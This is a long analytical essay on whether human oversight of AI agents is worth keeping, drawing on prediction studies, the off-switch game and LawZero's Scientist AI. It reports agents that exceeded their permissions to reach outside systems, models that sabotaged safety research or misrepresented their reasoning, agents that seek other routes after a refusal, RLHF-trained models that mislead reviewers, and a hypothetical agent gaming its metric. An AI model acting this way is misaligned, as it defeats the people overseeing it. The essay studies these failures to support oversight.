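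Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It found no others as serious. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet.

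Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so this rate doesn't measure how likely an agent is to misbehave when it gets the opportunity. When Mythos 5 had an open connection, a hard task and no filters, it went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs. The two figures are compatible because incidents can be rare overall when agents seldom have the opportunity to misbehave.

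The scan may also have missed some cases. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set containing the fourth incident. The larger scan found all four again, which is some evidence that it works, but Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. A model used as the reviewer can also miss bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an incident at Anthropic, because Mythos 5's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. Even so, if Claude had regularly broken into outside systems during training and testing, a search this large would very likely have found more than four incidents.

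Some evidence about sabotage is reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) found no confirmed case of four leading models undermining AI safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. Two Claude models often refused to help with the research, but a refusal is at least visible to the person asking. But in later tests of the same kind, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos series, continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also more likely to misrepresent its reasoning in its outputs, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do either. The institute tested only a limited number of scenarios and can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

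These results don't conflict with what happened in July. Souly and colleagues looked for sabotage, in which a model works against the people who gave it a job, while the July agents went too far in trying to finish the job. A model could honestly pass a sabotage test and still go too far in this way, so the test would tell a hospital little about whether an agent would cheat to lower its readmission count.

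### Safeguards off, and tasks that nobody could solve

A good deal of evidence supports the objection that the testers created the conditions for both incidents. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards and never intended to release the main model involved. It later found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. UK AISI had given its agents open internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

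The tasks also added to the pressure. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope.

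For these reasons, the July figures are a poor guide to how often an agent would do such things in ordinary use. Mythos 5's nine runs out of 43 don't mean that an AI agent would attack strangers at a fifth of the clinics that use one. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that the rate for a public product could be far lower, although the company measured it on one kind of task.

Faulty prompts don't explain every case, however, because UK AISI reports that in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though its instructions were enough to solve the task as intended. Impossible tasks also occur outside tests. Some of the clinic's patients will have to return to hospital whatever its agent does. If a parole table's 21 factors can't predict a case, the table gives a poor estimate and the clerk moves on to the next file. The agents given impossible tasks in tests kept looking for something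 else they could change, including the record and the scorer.

The objection also weakens the case for removing oversight. The filters, restrictions and monitoring that the testers left out are all ways for people to watch or limit an agent. If these safeguards are why an agent hardly ever breaks into other companies' servers, that is a reason to keep them. Most of them run automatically, so this is no argument for making a person approve every action. But a static predictor behaves the same way without any of them. Burgess's parole rule could not have changed the board's files, even if nobody had supervised it.

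## What does human oversight add if it lowers accuracy?

If the clinic's staff reversed some of the agent's decisions and, on balance, made them worse, the managers would have good reason to tell the staff to stop reversing them. The managers would still want someone to notice if the agent was steering sick patients towards another hospital, someone with the power to shut it down, and someone accountable to the patients' families.

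Oversight involves at least four jobs: correcting individual errors, noticing that a system is pursuing the wrong goal, stopping it, and keeping someone answerable for what it does. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, such as making a system more resilient and protecting people's dignity.

The studies of prediction measured only how well people correct single errors. Grove and Meehl compared experts with formulas case by case, and the 106 experiments on people and AI measured performance on the assigned task. None of these studies tested whether anyone would notice that a system had the wrong aim, or would switch it off in time.

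### What an accuracy score leaves out

Even a static predictor can need someone to notice when it goes wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a while, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so the workers saw the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers followed the score less often when it was wrong, even in cases where ignoring it required a supervisor's approval. Most of the errors were small, and the workers could also use information from the call and the family's records. A study that compares experts with a formula that is working correctly can't detect this benefit.

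An agent can reach a correct answer by a faulty method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a biology lab that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A reviewer who rejected it would have lowered the agent's score on the test while doing what the lab needed.

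Stopping an agent can also take more than refusing one of its actions. If a parole board ignores a score, the score has no further effect on that case. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed after a person refuses a request. If a nurse at the clinic refused to transfer a patient, the agent might suggest the other hospital to the patient's daughter. Someone has to be able to halt the whole system as well as refuse individual actions.

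Keeping someone answerable doesn't require a person to approve each action, because a law could make the hospital or the developer answer for whatever the agent does. Having a person review the agent's actions may even make accountability worse. Passi and Singh warn that such reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had no real way to prevent.

### The off-switch game

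A simple model shows why the power to block an action can be valuable even if the system is usually right. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action with value *U* to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it isn't certain what that is.

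Suppose the action has a 95 percent chance of being good, worth +1, and a 5 percent chance of being bad, worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, she permits the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.95 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than acting at once, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

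The benefit comes entirely from the link between her decision and the value of the action. If she tossed a coin, waiting would be worth half of 0.45, and the robot should go ahead without her. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives a formula for the gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative:

gain = σ² × (how strongly her decision responds to *U*) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

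The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the quality of the person's judgement. The second is the value that would be lost by waiting if she overruled the robot at random. When the robot is fairly sure of its plan and the person makes many mistakes, the second term is larger. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

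This formula partly supports people who want less oversight, since it implies that a bad enough reviewer is worse than none. But the model makes two generous assumptions, one of which is that the person rarely makes mistakes when a lot is at stake. At one setting (β = 2), she would wrongly block an action worth +1 about 38 percent of the time, but permit one worth −10 less than 1 percent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and says that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic.

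The other assumption is that the robot's goal matches the person's. An agent that aims for a low readmission count has no such reason to wait, because a person who understood its plan would block the transfers that lower the count. The clinic's power to stop the agent is then more valuable, but the agent also has a reason to avoid being stopped. Even a robot with exact information about what people want could benefit from waiting, because the person might know a fact that the robot lacks, as with Professor Glotz's broken leg.

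### When a poor reviewer is worth having

Now suppose the reviewer makes the same rate of mistakes on good and bad actions. She wrongly blocks a good action with probability *e*, and wrongly permits a bad one with probability *e*. (In the first section *e* was the system's error rate, which here is 5 percent.) A good action is still worth 1, a blocked action is worth 0, and a bad action costs *L*. The average value per action is:

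- without review: 0.95 − 0.05*L*
- with review: 0.95(1 − *e*) − 0.05*Le*

Review is better if *e* < 0.05*L* / (0.95 + 0.05*L*). When *L*, the loss from a bad action, is 1, *e* must be below 5 percent. When *L* is 10, *e* must be below 0.5 / 1.45, or about 34 percent.

A reviewer who is wrong 20 percent of the time therefore does harm or good depending on how much value a bad action loses. She lowers the average value from 0.90 to 0.75 if a bad action loses 1, but raises it from 0.45 to 0.66 if a bad action loses 10.

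Studies that count correct predictions give every mistake the same weight, so they resemble the setting where a bad action loses 1. Someone who overrides a formula substitutes another prediction instead of getting 0. For a yes-or-no prediction, that doubles both her possible gain and her possible loss, so the limit stays at 5 percent. Few experts are that reliable, which helps explain why overriding an accurate formula so often goes badly.

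The calculation doesn't depend on whether the system is an agent. A wrong risk score can contribute to terrible harm, and an agent that files email can make thousands of trivial mistakes. But an agent with broad permissions can take actions that are hard or impossible to undo, without a judge or a nurse in between, so *L* will often be larger. As in the first section, review is harder to justify when the system rarely goes wrong. If only one action in 1,000 is bad, the limit falls to about 1 percent even when *L* is 10, so routine approval may be pointless unless the stakes are also higher.

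But the calculation treats each action separately, so it undervalues reviewing an agent with the wrong objective. Suppose the clinic agent wrongly sends away one sick patient a week, and the reviewer misses 60 percent of these transfers. If the first one she catches leads the managers to shut the agent down, an average of 1.5 harmful transfers go through, compared with 52 a year without review. Catching a sound formula's mistake has no comparable benefit, because the reviewer learns little from it about the next one. The benefit depends on her having an independent chance of catching the error each week. If the agent attaches the same convincing explanation to every transfer, she may miss them all.

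### How people do when they watch agents

That last possibility is the most serious problem for defenders of human review. A reviewer could have a low error rate overall and still make most of her mistakes on the few actions she needed to block.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action approved 94.1 percent of the required actions and 40.3 percent of the excessive ones. Another 35 people first wrote rules that set certain kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when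 the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it 66.8 percent of the time.

Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, and an action can go beyond a request without doing harm. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Without that call, their approval rate for excessive actions falls to 32 percent, still several times the rate at which they blocked required actions.

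People with relevant skills do badly too when a mistake is hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python completed programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, such as ignoring refunds that should have been subtracted from a member's bill. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

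In 65 of the 71 cases, the participants did some checking beyond the required test, but it was often too general, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five cases they produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it. Success ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest. Advanced programmers caught more defects than beginners, while people with more experience of using agents did no better than others.

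Outside the laboratory, many users stop checking what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval was uninformative, for example because it showed only a short command that could run any code hidden in a script. Reports of failures can't show how often review succeeds, but they do show that an approval button may provide very little oversight. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time.

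Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve hundreds of actions get tired and pay less attention, and people who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it. The underlying problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, is that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time when the automation missed a problem or gave a false prompt, although they had the information they needed to catch the failure.

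Agents also produce more material than anyone can comfortably read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long.

Mitchell and colleagues offer an argument rather than a new experiment, and much of their evidence on lost skills comes from older kinds of automation or from self-reports. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise a chain of actions already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that adaptation is impossible. In the programming study, participants' success rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after they saw how their first three solutions had turned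 out. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks were aimed at the right thing. Practice alone may explain part of the gain.

### Mistakes that survive review

Training an AI can make its human reviewers less effective even if they stay alert. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from UK AISI, discusses plans to have AI agents do the research needed to make later AI systems safe. If developers train the agents on human approval, the training discourages the mistakes people catch and leaves the ones they miss.

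In a made-up example, an agent makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones, so they catch half overall. If training then removes the same share of each kind, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. The same reviewers now catch about 9 of these 50, or 18 percent. The agent has improved, since fewer errors get past the reviewers than before (41 instead of 50). But a manager who assumed that the reviewers still caught half would greatly overestimate how much protection they provided.

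An earlier experiment suggests that training can also make the remaining errors more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to get high scores from programs that imitated human judgement. The models barely became more accurate, but on questions about a long text, people accepted 65 percent of their wrong answers, up from 41 percent before training. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence and, in programming tasks, to write code that passed the simple tests people tend to run. The reviewers had only three minutes per question and ten per program, and today's models are far more capable, so the exact figures are out of date.

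Mitchell and colleagues point out that fatigue could contribute to this process. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as success, training will favour smooth summaries over ones that prompt questions.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' mistakes may also be hard to spot because some don't look like human mistakes. An agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. The argument applies most strongly to work where mistakes don't show up later. A clinic, by contrast, would eventually learn that its patients were returning to hospital, unless the agent had made sure that they went to a different hospital.

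### The calculation with a worse reviewer

Because of these findings, this analysis uses separate error rates for good actions the reviewer wrongly blocks and bad actions the reviewer misses. The table shows the average value per action when 5 percent of the agent's actions are bad and the reviewer wrongly blocks 6 percent of the good ones, as in Yan's study. Among the miss rates, 6 percent is hypothetical, 40 percent comes from Yan's study, 61 percent is the overall rate for hidden defects in the programming study, and 92 percent is the rate for that study's hardest task.

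| Who checks the agent | Bad action costs 1 | Bad action costs 10 | Bad action costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.90 | 0.45 | −1.55 |
| A reviewer who misses 6% of bad actions | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| A reviewer who misses 40% | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.11 |
| A reviewer who misses 61% | 0.86 | 0.59 | −0.63 |
| A reviewer who misses 92% | 0.85 | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| The agent isn't allowed to act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

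The objection succeeds in part. When a bad action costs 10, a reviewer who misses 92 percent of them is slightly worse than no reviewer. But a reviewer who misses 61 percent is still worth having, because she blocks few good actions and each bad one that she stops saves a lot. In general, review pays if

0.05 × *L* × (share of bad actions caught) > 0.95 × (share of good actions wrongly blocked)

With these figures and a cost of 10, she needs to catch only about 11 percent of the bad actions. The numbers combine results from different tasks and ignore the reviewer's time, so a hospital can't use them to decide what to do. But they show that evidence that oversight performs poorly isn't enough to justify removing it.

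The column for a cost of 50 matters most for agents with a lot of power. With any of the three reviewers based on real studies, the clinic ends up worse off than if the agent didn't act at all, and with no reviewer it ends up even worse. A manager who discovers that nobody can reliably check such actions has a reason to stop the agent from taking them.

### Less review, better review or less power

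If a reviewer misses 61 percent of bad actions, the best option depends on how much harm a bad action does. When the harm is below about 3, the clinic does better without her. Between about 3 and 29, she is worth keeping. Above 29, the agent shouldn't take that kind of action unless the clinic finds a better way to check it. If the reviewer misses 92 percent, review is the best option only when the harm is between about 14 and 19.

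Better review would widen that range. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, rotating people between tasks, and barring people from giving approvals they benefit from. These ideas come from research on automation, and Mitchell and colleagues have not tested them together. The programming study offers a little support for planted errors. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks.

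How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers miss the same errors. If each independently misses 61 percent of bad actions and either can block an action, together they miss 37 percent, but they also wrongly block nearly twice as many good actions as one reviewer would. If both miss the same subtle errors, the second reviewer catches few additional bad actions and still blocks more good ones.

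Weak review also makes the agent's record less reliable. Suppose the clinic's reviewers flag 2 percent of the agent's actions as bad, and every flag is correct. If they miss 61 percent of bad actions, about 5 percent of the agent's actions are actually bad. So someone who argues that people can't judge an agent's work can't also use those people's approval as proof that the agent is safe without oversight.

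Firm limits depend much less on anyone's attention. In Yan's study, the "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered, while people approved two thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. Users seldom chose "never", perhaps because it would also have blocked things they wanted, so an organisation may have to set such limits itself. Passi and Singh add that someone must have the authority to halt an agent or revoke its access, and the time and training to know when to do so.

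At the clinic, this could mean letting the agent send reminders and book appointments without approval. Staff would use the time saved to check prescription changes, including some with planted errors. The agent would have no permission to transfer patients, and a named manager could switch it off without having to prove that any particular decision was wrong.

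## Would limiting AI to prediction make the old evidence apply again?

The clinic could do more than bar its agent from transferring patients. It could use an AI system that only makes forecasts. The system might estimate that a patient has a 30 percent chance of returning to hospital if nobody visits her and a 12 percent chance if a nurse does, and the staff would then decide what to do. Such a system is much more like the parole table than the clinic agent. Someone who trusts the old studies could therefore argue that their findings will hold for advanced AI, as long as developers build it only to predict.

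### From tool AI to Scientist AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential version of this proposal in 2012. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes it at length and argues against it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can ignore the route, and nothing in the program's design would make it trick her into taking it. Karnofsky thought a tool and an agent could both start by working out which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a *tool AI* only displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives.

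Language models have made it harder to rely on limiting AI to prediction. They first learn by predicting human text, and people often write to get something. Gwern considered the risk of agent-like behaviour inside a tool mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed *Scientist AI*, a predictor that would avoid this problem. It would explain the world without trying to change it. People could use it to do research, build smarter AI more safely, and check the actions that agents propose. Marklund and colleagues expect agents with a fixed objective to become more dangerous as they become more capable, but Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution,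 the probabilities that the evidence supports, and more computing power should bring it closer to that solution.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build the system. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as a combination of a system's available actions, goals and intelligence. Taking away a system's permissions limits only its actions. LawZero wants to limit its goals as well, while making it as intelligent as possible. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed argument that this would be safe.

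### Marking claims as claims

In this design, developers would first convert the training documents into records of who claimed what, where and when. "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a certain website made this claim in 2025. Developers would enter only direct measurements, computational results and proven statements as facts. If the internet filled up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, the predictor would learn more about the people who write such pages, but it wouldn't necessarily assign a higher probability to the Earth being flat.

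Suppose half the clinic's patients take their pills as prescribed. Of those who do, 95 percent tell the clinic so, and of those who don't, 60 percent say that they do. A model that imitates patients would answer "yes, I take them" 77.5 percent of the time. But only about 61 percent (0.475 / 0.775) of the patients who give this answer really take their pills. Scientist AI is supposed to distinguish what a patient would say from what is true.

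During training, the predictor has to consider a claim's truth as one possible explanation for why a source made it. This gives it practice at judging truth even where nobody has measured the answer. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will learn to do this well because facts are usually the simplest explanation of what many different people say. They present this as an assumption for researchers to test. It is plausible for pills, since blood tests can reveal who takes them, but less convincing where sources copy one another's mistakes and measurements are rare.

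### Training that ignores consequences

Developers would then use consequence-invariant training. They could penalise the predictor for a forecast that doesn't fit the evidence, but they could never reward or select a version because of what its answers bring about. This rules out reinforcement learning based on the effects of those answers. It also rules out some ordinary business practices, such as trying two versions in hospitals and keeping the one whose patients do better. Developers could use those patients' outcomes only as data for a later training run. A company might find this rule hard to follow because it needs to please its customers.

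Changing what the answers cause should not change which answers training favours, by Kenton and colleagues' test, except when the question is about those effects. Bengio and colleagues express this mathematically by swapping possible futures that were equally likely beforehand. In their example, a point moves one step left or right at a time, and the published prediction influences which way it goes. Swapping left and right should produce the mirror image of the predictions. A predictor that steered the point to +5 from every position would have to push it right when it was at 0, but its mirror image would have to push it left. A predictor that is identical to its mirror image cannot push the point either way from 0, so it cannot steer the point to +5.

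The predictor could still steer the point to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. The formal requirement also applies to the training process, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make some lopsided errors. Fornasiere and colleagues have not yet worked out exactly how the formal requirement relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences. When a forecast could change its own outcome, developers would ask only what would happen if the system gave a particular answer. This leaves the system nothing to choose, but Fornasiere and colleagues call getting accurate answers to such questions an open problem.

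For Fornasiere and colleagues, even a classifier that gives double weight to one kind of case has a preference. So if the clinic wants to treat some errors as more serious than others, it would have to do that in the rules for using the predictor's answers.

### Withholding risky answers

The main rule of this kind is a guardrail. People first define a harmful event. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the chance of that event if it releases the answer and if it gives none, and then compares the two:

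increase in risk = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the chance of harm without an answer is 1 percent. The system releases an answer that raises the chance to 1.2 percent, because the log-odds rise by only 0.18. It withholds an answer that raises the chance to 3 percent, because the log-odds rise by 1.12. The same check can apply to an action that an agent proposes.

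Several small risks could still add up to a large one. If the system released ten answers with an increase of 0.18 each, and the increases added together, the chance of harm would rise from 1 to about 6 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they assume rather than prove that the total stays acceptable. The rule also treats giving no answer as the safe choice. For a patient with chest pain, getting no answer could be the most dangerous outcome. Bengio and colleagues say such settings need a separate analysis.

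Someone also has to define harm. According to the paper, the definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it isn't used to train the predictor, so training doesn't reward the predictor for exploiting its flaws. But a poor definition can still make the guardrail useless. If the clinic defined harm as a recorded readmission, the guardrail would approve a plan to send sick patients to another hospital.

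### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so it fails if the predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that a serious harm would usually require many such errors. In their example, the predictor checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1 percent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

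The authors offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply the share within a band. Then:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most *C* × *R*. The overall share is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed *C* × *R* either. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the limit is one in a million. If *R* is one in a thousand, the same *C* gives a limit of 1, which provides no protection.

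The argument therefore depends on two numbers that nobody can calculate directly. Consequence-invariant training is a good reason to expect *C* to be fairly small, since nothing in the training favours dangerous predictors. The case for a tiny *R* is weaker, because one fault could cause all 10,000 errors. For example, a predictor might treat emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless. If one in 10,000 predictors in some band had this fault and were dangerous as a result, *R* would be at least one in 10,000, however small a figure the independence calculation gave. Researchers could disprove a proposed value of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that they were rare.

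The theorem also measures danger by the best estimate that the data allow, rather than by what would happen. If the data contained no sign that emotional dependence was harmful, a predictor that missed the harm wouldn't count as dangerous. The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that use the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists these exclusions too, and adds that LawZero is now working on agentic extensions.

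The exclusion of honest mistakes matters for the comparison with formulas because those are the mistakes the old studies counted. Someone who wants to rely on Scientist AI needs evidence about honest mistakes as well as hidden aims.

### Would tools stay tools?

Even if a pure predictor is safe, people may prefer agents. Gwern argues that requiring a person to approve each step slows a system down. If people account for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, no improvement to the software can more than double its speed. Users also want results more than advice. For example, a driver would rather arrive than receive excellent directions. Gwern's examples include YouTube, which switched from predicting the next video to using reinforcement learning.

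Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. An agent can choose which data to study and which experiment to run next. For example, a trial that adapts to its early results can often finish with far fewer participants than a fixed trial. An agent can also behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

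The economic argument has held up well. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, themselves describe AI as moving from chatbots that answer questions to agents that work out how to achieve a goal. The argument about learning is more open to dispute. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could use probabilistic predictions to design experiments without training an agent to do science. Also, an agent that can behave like a tool will not necessarily do so when its users want it to.

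Stuart Armstrong adds in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose the clinic asks a tool for the best plan to reduce readmissions using the clinic's existing resources, which include the tool itself. A plan that lets the tool message patients and adjust prescriptions could easily beat one in which busy nurses carry out its advice. The best plan for many goals might therefore be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The plan might do this indirectly, by having the staff consult the tool constantly and do whatever it suggested.

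In the discussion below the post, one commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would stop. The reply was that this instruction doesn't limit what the plan contains. That is correct, but Armstrong's argument applies mainly to systems that search for plans, and a system that only estimates probabilities doesn't produce any. The managers could still ask it how many patients would return to hospital if they let it prescribe drugs. Its honest estimate might be low, and they might then let it prescribe. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more like an agent when each small change seems like a good idea. This seems the likelier danger, since it doesn't require the tool to have goals.

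### Putting agency in code that people can read

Bengio and colleagues accept that people will want systems that act, so they propose putting the agency outside the predictor, in a *scaffold*. This is code that calls the predictor and other tools and applies explicit rules that people have audited. In Lu and Bengio's example, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the weakness, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The scaffold compares these estimates with preset limits before allowing the installation. A scaffold can also search databases and run programs, so the whole system can gather information. But if developers trained the predictor itself on the results of its actions, the safety argument would no longer apply.

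This is a partial answer to Gwern, because the combined system could act quickly and look for the information it needs. However, it is hard to write readable code that can plan a patient's care. The paper allows the scaffold to get proposals from an untrusted agentic model, but the goals behind those proposals are in that model's weights, so auditors could see which checks the proposals had to pass without knowing the goals. Some of the old evidence might apply to the predictor doing the checking, but very little would apply to the agent. A good forecast also doesn't ensure that an agent uses it well. In a case from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), an agent took a risk score of zero as confirmation that it had met the procedural requirements, and repeated the action it had already proposed.

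Lu and Bengio treat the predictor as one of several layers of protection, which also include limits on access, independent checks, monitoring that the agent can't detect, and human approval for some decisions. So even Bengio, the leading advocate of non-agentic AI, is not using it to argue for less oversight of agents.

### Which of the old conditions would return

Suppose the design works as intended, and people use the predictor only for forecasts. Once trained, it would fit the definition of a static predictor, since it would keep no memory between questions and return only probabilities. It would also have no reason to influence its cases or its score, which is the most important of the conditions that the old studies held fixed. Its training data would be fixed in advance, and people would decide what to do with its answers.

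Other conditions would not return. Scientist AI is supposed to handle almost any factual statement people can put into words, rather than a choice between two outcomes. Researchers couldn't check many of its answers against records, because they would be about things nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions or what would have happened if the guardrail had allowed an action it blocked. The argument for Scientist AI's accuracy also concerns the questions people typically ask, so an unusual question could still get a confident wrong answer. And one blind spot in a guardrail that checks thousands of agents could let all of them take the same harmful action.

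The old findings would therefore apply again to questions like the old ones, such as each patient's chance of returning to hospital within 30 days. But the clinic doesn't need Scientist AI for those, because an ordinary formula would probably do well too. Scientist AI would be most valuable for questions such as whether an agent's plan could cause a disaster, and the old studies tested nothing similar. People would need new evidence that its forecasts were better than human judgement on such questions before relying on them instead.

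### How much of it exists

By late 2026, the evidence for the design was still almost entirely theoretical. The July paper sets out what converting the training data must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method, and it leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. The design also requires developers to train the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people. Developers could adapt an existing model for experiments, but the paper reports none.

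LawZero has the money to try building an AI limited to prediction. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero (2026) also reports that Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September. LawZero's research page lists no results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

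## What record could justify less oversight of an agent?

Nobody yet sells a Scientist AI, so a clinic that wants an AI to run its follow-up care will have to use an agent. Its managers might borrow an idea from the old studies and propose to judge the agent by its results, since results are why people came to trust statistical formulas. They could argue that if the agent works for long enough without doing serious harm, its record should outweigh any worries about its goals.

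That is a reasonable proposal. How much it supports depends on how long the record is and on how the agent produced it.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails in a share *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others, the chance that *n* cases in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

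*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The limit is about 1 percent after 300 trials without a failure, and about 0.1 percent after 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

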